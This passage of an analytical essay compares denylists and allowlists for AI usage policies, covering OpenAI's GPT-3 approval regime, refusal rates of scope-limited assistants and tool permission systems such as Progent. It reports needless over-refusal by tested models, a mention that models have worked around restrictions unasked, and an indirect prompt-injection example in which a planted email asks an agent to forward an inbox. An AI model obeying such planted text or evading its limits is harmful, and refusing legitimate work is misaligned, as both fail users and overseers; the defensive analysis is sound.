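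The total of 314 needs some care because 42% of the risks come from combining lists. The researchers created 72 by combining each kind of privacy violation with each kind of data, and another 60 by combining discriminatory activities with protected characteristics such as race or age. They left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because the companies' policies were too general to add categories, and including those policies would probably have reduced the overlap further. Like Klyman's earlier count, the study covers only what policies name, even though they forbid more than that.

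Governments' lists were shorter than the companies'. The EU's documents touched on 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven. Zeng and colleagues report that seven categories were common to all three jurisdictions, though they name ten. Whichever count is right, a developer could not have filled the gaps in its own policy by copying the law.

Merging all 24 documents would not have closed these gaps either. The merged list would contain every risk that somebody had written down by the spring of 2024. It would be much better than any single company's list, but it would still not cover the parts of N that nobody had yet imagined.

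### Closing the gaps with a general test

A catch-all clause can cover those parts because it replaces the list with a judgement. Legal scholars have long debated this trade-off. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law is given its content. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court supplies much of a standard's content afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed.

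Rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, because every driver has to guess what "excessive" means and every court has to decide. Suppose writing a rule costs R more than writing a standard, and each occasion on which someone applies the rule instead of the standard saves s. The rule is cheaper overall if it will apply on n occasions and

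n × s > R

Rules therefore suit common conduct better, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. A usage policy that has specific entries for familiar abuses and a catch-all for the rest is consistent with Kaplow's reasoning. The same reasoning explains why entries appear after a use has become common, since until then nobody knows how often it will occur.

Catch-all clauses differ in how much they cover. A ban on illegal activity, such as Anthropic's, prohibits only what legislators have already banned. If the statute is precise, the clause is fairly predictable, at least for someone who knows the statute. Mistral relied on this approach in 2024. Zeng and colleagues found that, beyond broad bans on illegal content, its policies had no prohibitions on societal risks such as political manipulation. The policies therefore allowed lawful manipulation.

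A test of harm, such as OpenAI's reserved right to withhold access in order to protect people, goes further and could cover almost any dangerous use, however novel. But a customer with an unusual and legitimate project can't tell from the clause whether OpenAI will object. One Google policy in the AIR sample prohibited "content that may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly in relation to sensitive or protected characteristics. Taken literally, this would prohibit an accurate but unfavourable job reference. Google surely didn't intend that, so users have to work out which content the policy prohibits.

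Courts reduce this uncertainty over time. Once a judge rules that 70 miles an hour is excessive on a certain kind of road, other drivers know this, and the standard becomes a little more like a rule. AI developers publish few of their decisions and, as Pandit and colleagues found, don't explain which violations lead to suspension. A catch-all in a usage policy can therefore stay just as vague for years.

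### The case for leaving the space open

So far the open space has looked like a defect. Its defenders regard it as the main point of a general-purpose technology.

Their first argument is arithmetical. Go back to the 1,000 new uses a year, of which 1% are harmful. With a six-month delay the denylist leaves five harmful uses open. An allowlist with the same delay blocks 495 good ones. If a harmful use does c of damage for each year it stays open, and a good use is worth b a year, the allowlist does better only when

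h × c > (1 − h) × b

With h at 1%, total harm exceeds total benefit only if the average harmful use does more than 99 times as much damage as the average good use does good. That is hard to believe of spam and academic cheating but easy to believe of help with a biological weapon. The dispute can therefore depend on whether the unlisted uses include a few as dangerous as weapons help, and an average over past misuse is weak evidence about that.

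OpenAI's 2022 account gives a real example of the value b. Customers used its models to synthesise large amounts of qualitative feedback, which had not been feasible before. An allowlist drawn up in June 2020 would probably have omitted this use. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured permission-based systems partly because a person who is wrongly shut out complains. This loss would have been hard to notice, though, because nobody complains about a product that no one was allowed to try building.

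The other argument is about liberty. In most free countries, people can act without permission, and the state must justify making something illegal. The reasons are practical as well as moral. Nobody in authority knows enough to list everything worth doing, and people who must ask first are at the mercy of whoever answers. The law also still applies to uses that a usage policy doesn't list, so someone who uses AI to defraud a pensioner is guilty of fraud even if the policy omits it.

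This is a strong argument, and I think it settles the matter for ordinary adults asking for ordinary help.

The principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted is weaker for an AI system acting on its own, because the principle protects people, and the law treats those who wield delegated power differently. In an English case from 1979, James Malone, an antiques dealer, sued the police for tapping his telephone. The judge, Robert Megarry, reasoned that England permits whatever it does not expressly forbid, and since no law forbade tapping, the police could do it. His ruling applied a freedom that makes sense for citizens to the state, and so gave the state a power that nobody had voted for. The European Court of Human Rights found in 1984 that the tapping had violated Malone's right to privacy, and Parliament passed a statute on interception the next year.

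An AI agent doesn't fit neatly on either side. Restricting an agent that drafts a letter for someone also restricts that person. But an agent that spends hours operating other people's websites with little supervision looks more like an official or an employee, whom we normally expect to have some authority for what they do.

### Leaving unlisted cases to the model

A developer can also train the model to judge unlisted requests for itself, instead of allowing or refusing them all by default. The same three-line denylist then gives better results. A pharmacy assistant with reasonable judgement would tell the parent of the child with the battery to get emergency help at once. It would refuse to write the fraudulent text message or identify the stranger in the queue.

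Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and it keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around, but it worries about how a model might generalise from following a rule rigidly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

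OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, contained objectives, rules and defaults. The rules included obeying the law and protecting privacy, while broad objectives, such as assisting the user and benefiting humanity, guided the model in cases the rules didn't cover. The Spec also ranks instructions: OpenAI's rules override a business customer's instructions, which generally override the user's.

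Kaplow's trade-off changes when a model applies the standard. A driver learns what "excessive" speed means from a court after the event, but a model decides before it helps, so the user learns the answer in seconds. The developer isn't bound by that decision, and a customer may get help from the model and still lose the account if a reviewer later disagrees.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on generated scenarios that required trading one legitimate principle against another. It found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' responses diverged significantly. Some divergence is harmless, since developers may want different things, but strong disagreement also tended to indicate problems in the written specifications, including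 principles that contradicted each other or allowed several readings. Every model tested refused some requests needlessly.

The researchers designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the results show where judgement fails, not how often it fails in ordinary use. The models also predate the January 2026 constitution. Hard cases are still the relevant ones here, because a request that no list covers is more likely than most to involve conflicting principles.

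Better judgement would not help a model detect misuse that is invisible within a single conversation. Anthropic's example of the prompts it saw during the distillation campaigns asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which any sensible model would do. The violation became apparent only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and detecting it took a system that could compare prompts across accounts.

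## What happened when models were limited to approved uses?

From June 2020 to October 2022, OpenAI ran GPT-3, a general-purpose model, under an allowlist. Nobody could launch a product built on the model without the company's approval. The experiment was large, but OpenAI published few measurements from it. Researchers have since measured narrower allowlists more carefully, in assistants limited to one job and agents limited to certain tools.

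### Getting a GPT-3 application approved

When OpenAI (2020) released GPT-3, it gave access only to a group of testers, because it couldn't anticipate everything the technology might lead to. Testers could experiment, but every application had to pass a review before it went live. According to *Going live*, a chapter of a 2021 Packt handbook for developers, an application was live once it served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately, and perhaps permanently.

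The rule covered some minor uses. On OpenAI's forum, a user called Cents asked whether it applied to a tool that only formatted documents, and learned that it did if more than five people received the output. Another developer also needed a review for a program that used GPT-3 to work out which musician a comment was about, but showed readers only a name from the program's own database.

Reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported the use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the users were. Open-endedness was a key factor, and OpenAI considered an application especially easy to misuse if anyone could type any prompt and get large amounts of text back. The developer could make the application safer by having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length or restricting it to a topic. Developers therefore had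 a better chance of approval if they turned the general-purpose model into a narrow product. The pharmacy's assistant, with its three-line allowlist, would have been a good candidate for approval.

OpenAI's guidelines sorted uses into those it almost always approved, those it decided case by case and those it disallowed. But Tingiris (2021) warned developers in *Exploring GPT-3* that they could find out whether OpenAI would allow an application only by submitting it. The book's sample app answered questions only from a file that the developer supplied. The guidelines suggested that OpenAI would almost always approve such an app, but approval was still not guaranteed.

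So the three groups were a forecast of what reviewers would decide, and the allowlist consisted of individual applications. Today's policies permit everything off the denylist plus the approved exceptions, (X \ D) ∪ E, whereas the GPT-3 regime permitted only E for live products.

The case-by-case group caused the most confusion. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted a rule that OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarisers if they took no more than a paragraph of input (150 tokens, or word fragments) and used its content filter. The developer wondered whether a program could split a 600-token text into four pieces and summarise each. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked to see applications that had succeeded, and another developer spotted a different way round the limit, which was to let users upload a document and get a summary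 by asking questions about it. The two developers with workarounds meant no harm, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI would treat these uses as summarising, a difficulty that affects any list of tasks.

OpenAI also required chatbots to serve a clear business purpose or offer users some other clear value. Its concerns included false medical information, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence. One developer complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that a change in these rules had made an application ineligible halfway through development. The thread also includes the objection that a game character should be free to say things that a medical chatbot should not.

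OpenAI required little paperwork for approval. Applicants filled in a review form describing their product, its users and its safeguards, and linked to a video of the product handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), an average of between one and two approvals per working day since the launch. Tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform by then.

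### Uses that escaped the review

Project December was an open-ended application, a website where anyone could pay $5 to open an account and design a chatbot with any personality. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, launched it in the summer of 2020 using someone else's GPT-3 login, according to *The Jessica Simulation*, a July 2021 article in the San Francisco Chronicle. One user, Joshua Barbeau, built a chatbot that imitated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, and talked to it for ten hours.

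Soon after that article appeared, OpenAI raised concerns that users could train racist or sexually explicit chatbots. It asked Rohrer to accept conditions that included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused and lost access in September 2021, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). By then the site had been open to the public for about a year.

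Whether the review failed by admitting Project December or by removing it depends on one's view of the project. Rohrer argued that consenting adults may choose to talk to an AI for their own purposes. Barbeau's use evidently mattered to him, and no list of approved uses from 2020 would have included it.

Even when a developer cooperates, reviewing an application does not control what other people do with its output. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) described a bot that posed as a human in October 2020 and posted about once a minute for more than a week on one of Reddit's busiest forums. Much of what it made up was harmless, but it also told a false story about recovering from suicidal thoughts, and people replied with sympathy. The text came from Philosopher AI, an application built on GPT-3. Its developer, Murat Ayfer, suspected that the bot was collecting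 text from the app automatically, and said that his bot detection seemed to have broken. A review of Philosopher AI's purpose alone would not have found this problem.

By its own count, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 by March 2022, and all of that misuse happened while approval was compulsory. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, nevertheless called the rate of misuse "really, really low" in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Given the number of developers, hundreds of cases could still be a low rate, but the rate could also seem low because OpenAI missed a lot of misuse.

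### Why OpenAI gave up prior approval

OpenAI dismantled its system of approved uses in steps. In November 2021, it ended the waiting list for access, crediting its progress on safeguards, but applications still needed approval before launch (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI also published a list of nine kinds of prohibited content, including hate, harassment, spam and malware, so developers had a denylist for content alongside an allowlist for applications. The list included adult content because OpenAI's system couldn't reliably tell acceptable material from harmful material.

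According to OpenAI's changelog, the company simplified its rules on copywriting in January 2022 and reorganised its guidelines in June around categories of application, each with its own requirements. On 25 October it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval before launching. They still had to send in a short description and a video, but OpenAI said on its new form that they could launch as soon as they had submitted it, provided they complied with the policy. OpenAI dropped the registration requirement on 9 November, and in February 2023 it merged its rules on uses and content into a single policy.

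OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it had ended the waiting list after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse, and that it wanted to avoid "excessive friction" for developers. When it stopped requiring developers to register their applications, it said that automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively while reducing friction, according to a developer who quoted the notice in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The changelog contains no figures that would test this prediction.

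Steven Adler, who joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety, described the wider loosening of its rules in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a podcast interview from May 2025. Early on, GPT-3 often produced "unhinged" text, the content filter was very inaccurate, and developers had to add the filter to their applications themselves. OpenAI later built better filters and trained more of the safety behaviour into its models, so it could be more precise about what it prohibited.

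Adler also cited a change of philosophy and competitive pressure as reasons the rules became more permissive. When a rival allowed a use without some safeguard, OpenAI gave that meaningful weight in deciding whether to allow it too, since the extra harm would be small. Adler recognized the risk that every company might reason this way and undercut the others. His account fits the end of approval well, though he wasn't explaining that change specifically.

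Other motives are plausible, but they are inferences. Review takes staff time, and OpenAI's applied team had about 30 people when Adler arrived. If 20,000 developers had each submitted one application, and each application had taken half an hour to review, the work would have taken 10,000 hours, or five to six people working full time for a year. That is nearly a fifth of the team, but a company growing so fast could have managed it. The delay caused by review may have mattered more than the wages. OpenAI also released ChatGPT three weeks after it ended registration, and it would have looked odd to hold customers' chatbots to a narrow purpose while offering the public a general-purpose one.

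Without advance approval, developers could launch faster, but they no longer got a ruling on their application before it had customers. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer recalled long delays under the old system and welcomed the change. Another worried about spending months on an application and learning only after launch that it broke a rule.

The episode shows that a company can run an allowlist for a general-purpose model, at least with a few hundred products and wide discretion. It is much weaker evidence about safety. OpenAI changed its models, filters and customer base over the same period, so even a reliable count of misuse before and after October 2022 would not isolate the effect of approval. No one knows how many good products developers never proposed. OpenAI's decision to stop is also weak evidence about a law that would bind every model developer, because one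 of the pressures Adler described, the permissiveness of rivals, would then be weaker.

### Assistants with one job

A business can also enforce an allowlist by telling the model to refuse everything outside its purpose. Lei and colleagues found that some models were good at refusing plain off-topic questions and others barely refused any. They then made the questions harder to recognise as off-topic by having a language model rewrite each exam question to resemble the assistant's normal work while still asking for the same thing. For the pharmacy's assistant, an algebra problem might become a calculation about tablet orders.

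The researchers repeated this for all 21 assistants, producing about 70,000 disguised questions in English. A second model judged that more than 98% of the rewrites preserved the original question. The researchers also had ChatGPT-5 generate 50 legitimate questions for each assistant. They kept only the questions that all three human checkers judged to be in scope and replaced the rest.

| Model | In-scope questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
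|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Qwen-3 was almost perfect on the plain questions but answered more than 70% of the disguised ones. Only Mistral refused most of the disguised questions. It also turned away 27% of legitimate customers in English and 51% in Hindi, so the same written allowlist was much narrower for Hindi speakers.

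Lei and colleagues combine the errors into one score. If a is the share of in-scope questions answered and r is the average of the two refusal rates, the score is

2ar / (a + r)

This gives Mistral 80.0 and Qwen-3 77.8, but a pharmacy would probably prefer Qwen-3. Suppose it receives 950 legitimate requests and 50 disguised off-topic questions. Qwen-3 would wrongly refuse about 9 customers and answer 36 of the off-topic questions. Mistral would answer only 12 of those questions, but it would wrongly refuse 255 customers. The score weights the two rates equally, regardless of how rare or harmful off-topic requests are. If the 50 requests were for fraudulent text messages, the pharmacy might prefer Mistral.

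Prompts that direct the model back to its stated purpose help. One version the researchers tried raised Llama-3.3's refusals of off-topic questions by 41%. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Real requests often fall partly inside the scope. A customer might ask the pharmacy's assistant to reorder her tablets and to check whether her neighbour takes the same ones. The assistant should do the first and decline the second. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 companies and generated requests that each involved several of a company's policies at once. Each request came with a statement of what a correct response should provide and what it should leave out. Across nine models, the error rate was 33.1%. The requests were designed to involve difficult combinations, so a real pharmacy should expect fewer errors, but a clearer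 list of permitted topics wouldn't prevent such requests.

### Permissions for tools

Allowlists work better when they apply to an agent's actions. An agent acts by calling tools, and each call has a name and arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. An ordinary program can check the call against a list without interpreting the conversation that led to it, much as a firewall checks a port number.

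Permission systems for agents commonly use three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a call go ahead, an ask rule pauses the agent until a person approves, and a deny rule blocks the call. If the pharmacy's assistant became an agent, its rules might look like this.

| Call | Rule |
|---|---|
| Look up a branch's opening hours | Allow |
| Reorder a prescription for the customer who has logged in | Allow |
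| Refund a customer | Ask a member of staff |
| Open another customer's record | Deny |
| Anything else | Deny |

The last row blocks everything unlisted by default, which makes the table an allowlist. If the default were "allow", the table would be a denylist, and if it were "ask", the table would resemble the graylist that Sedgewick and colleagues describe for unknown programs. Deny rules are still useful in an allowlist because they can make exceptions to a broad permission. For example, an administrator might let an agent read every file in a folder except the one that holds passwords. The same scheme works for websites, with addresses in place of files.

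A fixed list still has a problem when the agent does many kinds of work. Let A(T) be the calls that task T requires. A list that serves every task must permit all of them at all times:

A(T₁) ∪ A(T₂) ∪ … ∪ A(Tₙ)

An agent needs permission to send email when the user wants to write to Alice, but not when the user wants a summary of unread messages. In the second case the permission is dangerous, because an attacker may have planted an instruction in one of those messages, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

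*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used a separate allowlist for each task. A language model drafts the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the proposed list allows no calls that the current one doesn't, Progent applies it automatically. If it allows new calls, the change needs approval. Conventional software for checking logical formulas compares the two lists, rather than the language model, so persuasive wording in an email has no effect on the result.

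In one example, a user asks an agent running under Progent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first, the policy lets the agent only search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy therefore has to expand, with approval, to let the agent read messages and post on Slack. It then narrows automatically so that the agent can post only to that user. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule permits the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

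Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers try to hijack agents. On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, Progent cut their success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents maintained their performance on legitimate tasks on both benchmarks. Progent did far better than the scope-limited assistants, but the studies measured different things. Progent has to detect forbidden calls, which arrive in a fixed format, whereas the assistants had to detect forbidden purposes from free text.

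*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* and other critiques point out that the protection covers only the calls.

That 2026 paper notes that Progent does not stop attacks on the agent's written answers, so a planted instruction could still make a summary misleading. It adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong when writing them by hand. It also says that planted text might cause an update to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step guards against such an update only if whoever approves it is paying attention.

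### Why people stop reading approval requests

Shi and colleagues reject the idea of asking the user about every call, because it takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent. There is also a reason to expect that users who are asked constantly will stop checking. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, L the loss from approving a harmful one, and c the cost of checking properly. Checking pays only when

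p × L > c

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, approving it would cost £100, and a proper check takes a minute worth 30p. The check saves 10p on average and costs 30p, so a sensible user clicks "approve" without reading. A few hundred harmless requests will also make harmful ones seem rarer than they are. Employees facing a deadline have even less reason to check if their employer bears the loss.

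Once a user approves every request, ask rules permit the same actions as allow rules and only add a short delay. The remedy is to ask rarely, and only when L is large. The pharmacy might let its agent make refunds under £20 and have it ask staff about larger ones. Progent limits requests by asking only about new permissions, and on AgentDojo just 6% of policy updates needed approval. Longer jobs could still wear people out, since an agent that proposed 500 updates in a day would need 30 approvals at that rate.

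### Tools that can do almost anything

An allowlist of tools is only as narrow as the broadest tool on it. A "look up opening hours" tool does one thing, but a command line, which lets a program run typed instructions on a computer, can read and delete files, install software and contact other machines. If the pharmacy denies its agent the "delete file" tool but allows the command line, the agent can still delete files. Coding agents need a command line for much of their work, so their owners can't simply leave it off the list.

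A browser has the same effect on a smaller scale. The owner can limit it to approved websites. This works well for a page that lists opening hours, but an approved webmail site lets the agent email anyone.

Rules about arguments can limit what such tools do. Progent can require an argument to match a particular value or pattern, so an owner could allow only a few exact commands. Blocking dangerous commands and allowing the rest would bring back the weakness listed in MITRE's register, because the same command can be written in many ways. Models have sometimes worked around restrictions without being asked to, so an owner can't assume that a model will miss these gaps.

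Engineers often restrict what a general tool can reach. They run the command line in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only certain files and can connect only to certain addresses. The agent can type any command, but a command to delete the customer database fails because the database isn't in the sandbox. The sandbox still needs an allowlist of files and addresses, and a coding agent that can't download a library it needs will soon need someone to extend the list.

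## Can a general-purpose model's tasks be separated well enough to list?

Unlike a tool call, a customer's request to the pharmacy's assistant has no name to look up, so an allowlist of tasks must meet three conditions. People must usually agree on whether a request falls under an entry (agreement), the requests under each entry must rarely be harmful (safety), and the entries together must cover most of what users legitimately want (coverage).

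Each of these qualities is easy to achieve alone. "Answer questions" covers a great deal and would cause few arguments, but it also permits questions from people planning to poison someone. "Tell customers when the station branch opens on Sunday" is clear and harmless, but helps almost nobody. The pharmacy's three lines do fairly well on all counts, but the developer of the underlying model faces four obstacles: one request fits many descriptions, there is no natural level of detail for describing tasks, some tasks can involve any content, and permitted steps can combine into something that nobody permitted.

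### One request, many descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house's tank. He moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people in the house. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of one act. Donald Davidson agreed, while Alvin Goldman argued that the man performs several distinct acts. *Act individuation and basic acts*, a seminar handout, illustrates the dispute with someone who turns on a light by flipping a switch, which is one act for Anscombe and Davidson but at least two for Goldman.

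The pharmacy's compliance officer can ignore the metaphysics but still has to draft the list. A customer might ask what happens if someone takes more paracetamol than the leaflet advises. By answering, the assistant explains a leaflet, which line 3 of the allowlist permits. It also describes the effects of an overdose and may help a poisoner. The officer must decide which description counts, on Anscombe's view, or how many of the acts need permission, on Goldman's.

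Let W(x) be all the true descriptions of what the assistant does in answering request x, and let L be the descriptions on the allowlist. A lenient reading permits the answer if at least one description is on the list:

W(x) ∩ L ≠ ∅

A strict reading permits it only if all of them are:

W(x) ⊆ L

The lenient reading permits helping the poisoner, because that help also counts as explaining a leaflet. The strict reading blocks nearly every answer, because any answer also fits descriptions the officer never thought to list, such as "writes a sentence in English".

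A denylist works better here because it forbids an answer if any true description of it is on the list. Similarly, the man at the pump can't defend himself by pointing out that he was also filling a tank. An author can get the same advantage from an allowlist by reading it leniently and adding prohibitions that override it, as deny rules do for an agent's tools.

Matching a request to a listed task requires knowing which descriptions of the request are true, and its text often doesn't reveal this. Anscombe observed that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others, and that we find out which by asking the person "Why?" An assistant can ask too, and a parent may explain that her son has taken six tablets, but a poisoner can give the same answer.

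Even harmless conversations can be described in very different ways. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They used the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, which breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks and more general work activities. For each conversation, a language model picked out every activity that matched what the user wanted and, separately, every one that matched what Copilot did. It found an average of about three for the user and six for Copilot, and in 40% of conversations the two sets had no activities in common.

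Some of that gap is expected, since a user who wants to learn something and a chatbot that explains it are doing different things. But an allowlist based on what users want to do would have quite different entries from one based on what Copilot does, even though both would describe the same conversations.

### How finely to divide

The officer could permit "questions about medicines" or, more narrowly, "questions about overdoses". The paracetamol question belongs to both. Suppose that people who mean harm ask 10 of every 1,000 questions about medicines, and that 100 of the 1,000 are about overdoses, including 8 of those 10. The broad entry is then 99% safe and the narrow one 92% safe. The question itself does not determine which figure the officer should use.

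Philosophers call this the generality problem. The best-known version concerns another of Goldman's theories, reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which type of process that is. In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. She has formed a belief by sight, but she has also judged a tree by the shape of its leaves and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types of process differ widely in reliability, and there is no end to the others one could name.

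Conee and Feldman object to letting the reliabilist pick whichever type gives the right verdict in each case. They compare this to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which has no content until someone explains what makes a horse suitable. An allowlist entry for "appropriate questions about medicines" has the same defect, and everyone can accept it because it leaves all the sorting to whoever applies it. Conee and Feldman also reject "belief based on adequate evidence" as a type, since it assumes the judgement that the theory was supposed to explain. "Legitimate research" would make a similar assumption on a list of uses.

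They conclude that the problem looks insoluble. Others have since proposed solutions, but PhilArchive's introduction to the subject treats the question as open. The relevant type must be neither too broad nor too narrow, and no proposed way of finding it has clearly succeeded.

In one respect, the compliance officer has an easier task than the reliabilist, who needs the right type for every belief that anybody holds. The officer can simply choose some entries and announce them. Conee and Feldman accept that this can work. In their example, Jones can start an old car by putting it in gear while it rolls downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and then turning the key. Once he has named these three ways, people easily understand which process he means when he calls the one he just used reliable. The pharmacy's three lines narrow the options in much the same way, so two employees who have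 to place a request under one of them will mostly agree on which one.

A developer has to choose the options for everybody, and researchers who tried something similar found no obviously right number of groups. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an attempt to group O*NET's tasks into general kinds of work. The researchers started with 18,796 task statements, kept those from occupations that need at least moderate preparation, and grouped them by similarity of meaning. Successive rounds produced 38, 39, 16 and 19 groups. They discarded the first three results, merged one group into another by hand, and settled on 18. That is a reasonable choice, but an allowlist built on the 39 groups would have divided the tasks differently.

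AI companies have also chosen different levels of detail, each suited to the question the company was asking. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three of them matched conversations to O*NET. Anthropic reported results for individual tasks, Microsoft used the 332 "intermediate" activities, and OpenAI combined those activities into broader groups and added 24 categories of its own.

It can also be unclear where one task ends and the next begins. Weatherson points out in *The Temporal Generality Problem* that we have to pick out the process that produced a belief before we can ask what type of process it was, and that there are many candidates for both. Similarly, a customer who asks about a leaflet, then adds "and for a child?", then "what if he's already had some?", could be counted as making one request or three.

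Researchers have had to separate tasks by convention. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a 2025 study in which automated tools sorted users' messages, so that no researcher had to read them. The tools labelled one message at a time and could use the ten before it as context, because some people keep a single long conversation that jumps between topics. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified prompts to Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot. They took one prompt per conversation and used three others as context, since a prompt such as "give me 10 more" cannot be understood alone.

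### Tasks that can hold anything

A container task is one, such as translating or writing code, whose content can be almost anything. Write translate(x) for the act of translating x, where x is any text. An allowlist that permits translation permits translate(x) for every x. Nearly every text is also a translation of some other text, so

{translate(x) : x is a text} ≈ all texts

To help customers who don't read English, the officer might reasonably add "translate on request" to the pharmacy's allowlist. But this would also let a fraudster have his fake pharmacy message translated into Polish. The entry is unsafe even though no one could dispute that it covers his request.

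Tasks such as "translate", "explain", "write" and "code" differ in how much the model contributes. Someone who asks for a translation of a harmful text already has the text, and gains only a version in another language. "Explain", "write" and "code" are riskier entries because the user can supply one sentence and the model supplies the rest. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives some idea of the difference. On a scale from one to five, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. Translations and calculations were among the lowest-rated outputs, while apps, games and presentations were among the highest. Whoever writes the list could therefore be less strict about translation than about code, though a threat or a fraud is more dangerous in a language its victim can read.

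A list that left out tasks that can be about any subject, such as explaining or editing, would miss much of what people use a model for. When Anthropic sorted Claude conversations into more than 30 types by their main output, the most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Almost a quarter of the workplace Copilot prompts from February 2026 that Counts and colleagues classified were requests to edit text.

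The type of output also does not reveal its purpose. Anthropic found that 42% of the conversations that produced translations were for work and 44% were personal, so a list that permits "translation" permits both. Categories such as recipes are easier to classify by purpose, since more than 80% of those conversations were personal, but they raise few concerns.

The officer could make the translation entry safe by restricting x to medicine leaflets. If the chain sells 400 medicines with printed leaflets and wants each leaflet in 20 languages, there are only 8,000 possible outputs, and a translator and a pharmacist can check every one before a customer sees it. But the chain could then put the translations on an ordinary web page and do without the model.

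### Permitted steps that add up to something else

A series of permitted tasks can add up to one that the allowlist doesn't permit. Suppose a pharmacy's allowlist lets its AI assistant explain medicine leaflets but doesn't include diagnosis. A customer with a cough asks the assistant to explain the leaflet for one cough medicine, then another, and each time she asks which kind of cough it is for and which symptoms mean she should see a doctor. Each answer explains a leaflet, but together the answers more or less diagnose her.

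An author can't fix this by reviewing the combinations in advance. A list with m entries allows

mᵏ

sequences of k steps. With three entries and five steps that is 243, which somebody could check in an afternoon. With 50 entries it is 312.5 million. Nearly all of these will be harmless, but the list gives no clue as to which ones aren't.

A permitted task can also need steps that the list leaves out. To reorder a prescription, the assistant may have to convert a date, look up a postcode and work out what a customer meant by "the little white ones". Counts and colleagues found an average of 1.68 work activities in what users wanted from a conversation and 3.26 in what Copilot did for them. If the officer lists only whole tasks, someone has to decide which steps each one includes, but a list of steps alone wouldn't limit what the assistant may do by combining them.

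A better approach is to judge the whole conversation as it goes along. An assistant that did this could notice after the third leaflet that the customer wants a diagnosis and send her to a pharmacist. This approach wouldn't help when the steps are spread over many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude, or when a person does the last step without the model.

### Listing the operation, the subject and the audience

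Since "explain" is too broad, the obvious repair is to list "explain medicines to adult customers" instead. Each entry then names an operation, a subject and an audience. With 50 operations, 200 subjects and 10 audiences, the list has

50 × 200 × 10 = 100,000 entries

If somebody spent five minutes deciding on each of the 100,000 entries, the job would take over 8,000 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. Even then, 200 subjects is not many. "Medicines" would be a single subject, so the paracetamol question and the cough leaflets would fall under the same entry. Dividing each subject into ten would bring the list to a million entries.

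The list's author could judge each operation, subject and audience separately, which takes only 260 decisions, and permit every combination of approved parts. But parts that are acceptable separately can be unsafe together. Persuasive writing is an acceptable operation, as medicines are an acceptable subject and children an acceptable audience, yet no pharmacy should want its assistant to persuade children to take medicines. The author therefore has to add exceptions, and finding them all requires reviewing the 100,000 combinations.

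The extra detail also gives the system more chances to be wrong. If it identifies each part correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only

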